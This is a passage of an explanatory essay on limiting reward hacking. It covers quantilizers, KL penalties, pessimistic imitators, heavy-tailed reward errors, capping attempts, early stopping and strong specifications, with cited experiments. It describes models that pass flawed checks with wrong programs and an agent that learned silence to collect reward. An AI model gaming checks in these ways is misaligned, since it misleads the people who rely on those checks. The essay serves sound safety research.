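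Developers could instead quantilize over whole batches, by drawing many batches of 1,000 programs, ranking the batches by average speed, and picking one from the top tenth. The factor of ten would then apply only once, whatever combination of programs caused the harm. But large batches barely differ in average speed, so the average program in a chosen batch would be at about the 52nd percentile for speed, compared with the 95th when developers quantilize each program separately.

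### Losing the trusted base distribution

Quantilizing a model that has already trained against a faulty check preserves the effects of that training, as with the LongCat prover. The base distribution can also drift if developers retrain the model on its own selected outputs. A commenter on *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, an essay about building quantilizers from language models, suggests such retraining as a way to improve the work the model ordinarily produces.

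Each round of quantilizing limits how much more likely an output can become relative to the previous round, not to the original model. With q = 0.1, each round can make an output up to 10 times as likely, so three rounds can make it 1,000 times as likely. If shortcuts always rank highest, the unintended share for the sorting contract rises from 0.1% to 1%, then 10%, then nearly 100%. The essay describes the suggestion as only slightly reassuring, because a series of small improvements could still lead from ordinary human work to a dangerous model.

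Something similar happens with the KL penalty in reinforcement learning if developers periodically reset the reference point to the current model. Each stage multiplies an output's probability by a factor proportional to exp(r/b), where r is its reward and b is the penalty weight. After k stages the factor is exp(kr/b), which is the same as one stage with the weaker penalty b/k, as *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking* (2026) points out. In the earlier example with a small bonus for short programs, one stage with b = 0.1 raised the unintended share from 0.1% to 0.3%, and ten stages would raise it to 96%.

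In that paper's experiments, however, resets produced significantly higher true reward than a single stage did. The researchers attribute this to how training proceeds, which the formula for the optimum leaves out. So a drifting base distribution removes the guarantee but does not always worsen the result.

Limits on individual steps are also weaker than they look. If a developer quantilizes each of the 20 steps a model takes to write a program, with q = 0.5, the bound for the complete program is a factor of 2^20, or about a million. Quantilizing over complete programs with the same q would give a factor of 2. Blocking unusual steps has the same weakness. If an unintended plan needs ten steps that each have a probability of 0.2, a monitor that blocks only steps with a probability below 0.1 lets them all through, even though the base distribution would produce the whole sequence only about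 once in ten million attempts. Sampling and ranking complete programs avoids this problem, but an agent that has to respond to events over several months can't sample its whole course of action in advance.

### Is a quantilizer an optimizer in disguise?

One objection is that a quantilizer is roughly a perfect optimizer that can make only log2(1/q) bits of choices. Imagine a fixed list of programs drawn at random from the base distribution. About one in every 1/q programs is in the top fraction q, so an optimizer will probably find one fairly early in the list. Specifying its position takes about log2(1/q) bits. For q = 0.1 this is 3.3 bits, enough to choose one of ten programs. On this view, anyone who wouldn't trust a powerful optimizer just because its output is short shouldn't trust a quantilizer either.

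The comparison is sound, but restricting an optimizer to a few bits does limit the damage if the base distribution is safe. By the earlier best-of-ten calculation, an optimizer choosing from ten ordinary sorting programs returns a wrong one at most 1% of the time, the same as the quantilizer's bound. With 20 bits, it can choose from a million programs, of which about 1,000 are wrong, so the restriction no longer provides any protection.

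How many bits a task needs depends on the base distribution. Selecting one particular 100-character program from random strings over a 64-symbol alphabet takes 600 bits, and it still takes 560 if a trillion different strings would work. At that level of selection the bound is meaningless. But a model that already writes a passing sort 30% of the time needs only 1.7 bits of selection to produce one every time.

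*Quantilizers and Generative Models* raises a more practical objection. Each additional bit doubles the number of samples, so 10 bits take about 1,000 draws and 20 bits take about a million. Using a larger model, or training one for longer, might be a more efficient way to get better results. It also argues that quantilizing makes a model more dangerous to the extent that it makes the model more powerful. One commenter replied that a quantilizer is meant to be safer than an optimizer, not safer than the model it samples from. The commenter saw a bigger problem in the possibility that the training distribution was already unsafe.

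### When the base distribution is an imitation

People may trust the humans who wrote the training data, but a quantilizer samples from a model that imitates those humans. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows why staying close to the model may not mean staying close to the humans.

Suppose the humans never take a certain harmful action and the model takes it 0.5% of the time. The model is excellent by the usual measure of imitation, since the KL divergence of the humans' behavior from the model's is only 0.007 bits. But a quantilizer with q = 0.01 could take the harmful action half the time. Even an agent that behaved exactly like the model, and so had zero KL divergence from it, would have an infinite KL divergence from the humans.

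Cohen and colleagues prove a stronger result about an idealized Bayesian imitator. It considers every computer program that might describe how the humans choose their actions, and weights each by how well it fits the record. Each extra bit of length halves a program's initial weight. Any program that fits the record can be changed to behave the same way until some new event occurs, and then maximize the reward. If this change adds 20 bits, the new program has about a millionth of the original's weight, and observations can't distinguish the two until the event happens.

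When the event does happen, an agent can switch to maximizing the reward with a total KL divergence of about 20 bits, no matter how long it continues. The 20 bits are illustrative, but the theorem gives a similar limit that depends on how simple the reward and the event are to describe. More training data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that have yet to occur, and their number falls extraordinarily slowly.

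Cohen and colleagues also ran an experiment with Mixtral, an open-weight language model from 2023. An agent played a teacher in a written conversation and earned a reward when the student's replies had a positive tone. Mixtral wrote the student's part and served as the base distribution. The agent's KL budget for the whole conversation was fixed at either 10 or 20 nats (14 or 29 bits).

With the larger budget, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and an empty reply counted as neutral, which earned half the maximum reward. The first few silences used much of the agent's budget. After that, Mixtral itself predicted more silence, so continuing it used almost none. With the smaller budget, the agent did the same less reliably. A language model acting as judge preferred the original model's conversations to those of the 20-nat agent 89% of the time, and to those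 of the 10-nat agent 85%.

A budget of 10 nats allows behavior with a probability of about 1 in 22,000 under the base distribution. The researchers doubt that as many as 1 in 22,000 real conversations include a teacher who repeatedly answers remarks with silence. They also found that the silences were no less frequent in longer conversations, although the same budget covered more words. They therefore advise developers to limit the total KL divergence rather than the divergence per word.

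The experiment shows that an agent can sustain a simple, unwanted behavior while adding little KL divergence from its base model, but it does not confirm the whole theory. Silence is a simple behavior, but not because it maximizes reward, and the researchers say today's systems are too weak to show the predicted failure exactly. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 would be much more restricted than these agents, since its KL divergence from its base distribution can never exceed 2.3 nats.

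As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose a pessimistic imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible hypothesis about the humans assigns to it. If three hypotheses give an action probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0, the imitator uses 0. The probability left over is the chance that it asks a human for help. These requests interrupt the agent, but they become less frequent over time. As long as the correct hypothesis is among the plausible ones, the imitator never makes an action more likely than the humans do, so any limit relative to the imitator also holds relative to the humans. Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version of the imitator.

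### Rare outputs with enormous scores

Even if people fully trust the base distribution, a KL limit also allows a very rare output to become many times more likely, because it limits only the average change in the logarithm of an output's probability. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if scores have a heavy tail, a model can reach any average score while staying arbitrarily close to the base distribution.

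Suppose the probability of a score above t is 1/t³. Scores above 1,000 then occur once in a billion outputs. Raising their probability to 1% adds at least 10 to the average score but moves the distribution by only 0.22 bits. Raising the probability of scores above a million to 1 in 100,000 also adds at least 10, but moves the distribution by only 0.0004 bits. If those scores come from errors, nearly all the outputs are only as good as before, even though the average score is higher.

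A quantilizer doesn't allow this, because its limit applies to every output. With q = 0.1, it can raise a probability of one in a billion to at most one in 100 million. But a quantilizer selects outputs above a threshold, and a smaller q raises that threshold. Like El-Mhamdi and Hoang, Kwa and colleagues find that with heavy-tailed, independent errors, the average true value falls back to its original level as the threshold rises, so a very small q adds risk without adding value.

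The results are much better when errors are light-tailed and independent of true value. If true value has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty can then raise it as far as one likes. The two open reward models tested mostly appeared to have light tails. But light tails aren't enough if the errors depend on true value. For example, if a scorer makes large errors only on middling outputs, the highest scores will go almost entirely to middling outputs.

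Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded score prevents the catastrophic case. A pass/fail check is bounded, but it still doesn't distinguish a program that sorts correctly from one that returns the empty list.

The problem can also return when a developer scores programs by how many times faster they run than a reference sort. A program that returns the empty list takes the same time for any input, so its score grows without limit as the test lists get longer. Capping the score would prevent this, but it can also remove information that matters, such as a trading system's rare but real very large losses.

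### Other ways to limit the shift

Some alternatives to quantilizing act on only one of the mechanisms that can raise the unintended share:

| Remedy | What it prevents | What remains | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return the first output that passes | Selection by a second score | Unintended outputs that the model already favors | Ordinary rather than excellent results |
| Cap the number of attempts | A rising share from hard tasks | Unintended outputs that are easy to write | Hard tasks go unanswered |
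| Stop training early | Later declines in true performance | Unintended outputs learned before the stop | Some of the benefit of training |
| Fix the result completely | Selection among different results | Specifications that are wrong | More work, and no room for acceptable variation |

Returning the first accepted program means not selecting for speed, which may matter little if most programs that really sort run at similar speeds. Taking the first acceptable result would be a larger loss in a search for record-breaking mathematical objects, where only the best result matters. The method also doesn't help with a model that deliberately looks for gaps, since its first passing program may exploit one.

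#### Capping attempts

In the earlier example with equal numbers of sorting and hard requests, a search capped at 25 attempts answers 99.99% of the sorting requests but only 0.03% of the hard ones. The overall unintended share is about 0.12%, compared with 46% for a budget of a million attempts.

With a cap on attempts, almost nobody with a hard request gets an answer. With a million attempts, about 9% of hard requests would get an intended program. Whether those programs are worth having depends on the harm from the other 91% and on whether someone can check the answers before using them. A cap also gives no protection when the unintended program is the easy one to write. If a model's first attempt almost always returns 0 and the contract accepts it, even a cap of one attempt won't prevent the unintended result.

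#### Stopping training early

Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, derive a rule for stopping before a flawed reward does harm. They describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each situation. Expected reward is linear in these frequencies, so the true and flawed rewards correspond to two directions in the same space, separated by an angle θ.

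At first, training can move straight in the direction of the flawed reward. This also raises the true reward if θ, the angle between the two rewards, is below 90°. Eventually training reaches the boundary of the possible policies and has to turn. If it then moves at an angle φ to the flawed reward, its angle to the true reward is φ + θ in the worst case. In that case, the true reward falls when φ + θ exceeds 90°, or equivalently when cos φ < sin θ.

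The developer can measure cos φ by dividing the reward gained per unit of movement by the maximum possible gain per unit. If θ is at most 30°, for example, training should stop when this ratio falls below one half. For the kind of training the researchers consider, this stopping point has the highest worst-case true reward of any point along the path.

Tests of the rule used small simulated environments, such as grids and random decision problems with up to 512 states. When training continued to the end, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 cases. The rule prevented every such fall, but it also stopped many runs that would have kept improving, and lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the size and type of environment. If the developer underestimates θ, the result can be as bad as with no rule.

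Preventing a fall in true reward also does not guarantee that the unintended share stays low. Suppose training converts half of a model's failed sorting attempts into true sorts and the other half into wrong programs that pass. The frequency of true sorts rises from 30% to 65%, so the rule would not stop training. But the share of accepted programs that are wrong rises from 0.1% to 35%.

A developer also needs information from outside the check to know when to stop. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that no one can tell from a record of outputs and verdicts whether the check has accepted any wrong answers. For example, two authors could write the same ordering contract, one wanting a true sort and the other content with any ordered list. Training would produce the same kind of record for both, although only the first author would get unintended outputs.

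For the same reason, no adjustment based on those records alone, including a KL penalty, can guarantee fewer unintended outputs without risking the loss of intended ones. An adjustment that helps one author may hurt another whose contract is identical.

Audits can supply the missing information, but they take work. Suppose 60% of a model's programs pass and 5% of those are unintended. If further training raises the pass rate to 61% but also raises the unintended share of passing programs above about 6.6%, the model writes fewer intended programs than before. To detect a change that small, an auditor would have to inspect roughly 1,700 passing programs from before the training and another 1,700 from after it.

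Moya and colleagues also use audits to correct training instead of stopping it. They use the audit labels to push each update away from wrong answers the verifier accepted and towards correct ones. In an experiment with a language model, the verifier's reward rose while correctness fell, and the correction reversed the fall even though people had audited only some of the outputs. The correction has to outweigh the pressure from the faulty reward.

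#### Leaving nothing to select

A strong specification permits only one result, so no form of search can cause the shift. If that result is the one the author wanted, using a second score also becomes much safer.

Once such a specification is written, someone has to confirm that it is strong. Of the 587 strong specifications in the two benchmarks that Silva and colleagues studied, their tool certified 515 automatically. Others needed extra proof steps. In one example, a contract fixed the length of a list and every element in it, but Dafny did not prove on its own that two lists meeting the contract had to be equal. The researchers added a few lines that stated this.

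Some tasks also have many acceptable answers. A route planner may find two equally short routes, and a strong specification would need an arbitrary rule for choosing between them. A program that randomly produces different results on the same input falls outside the definition. For tasks such as writing a clear explanation, nobody knows how to specify a single correct result, and few people would want to.

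The definition covers the values a program returns and the data it changes, but not its running time or memory use. This freedom is useful for sorting because, once the contract includes the missing line about the elements, a developer can collect 10,000 accepted programs and keep the fastest, which will still sort correctly.
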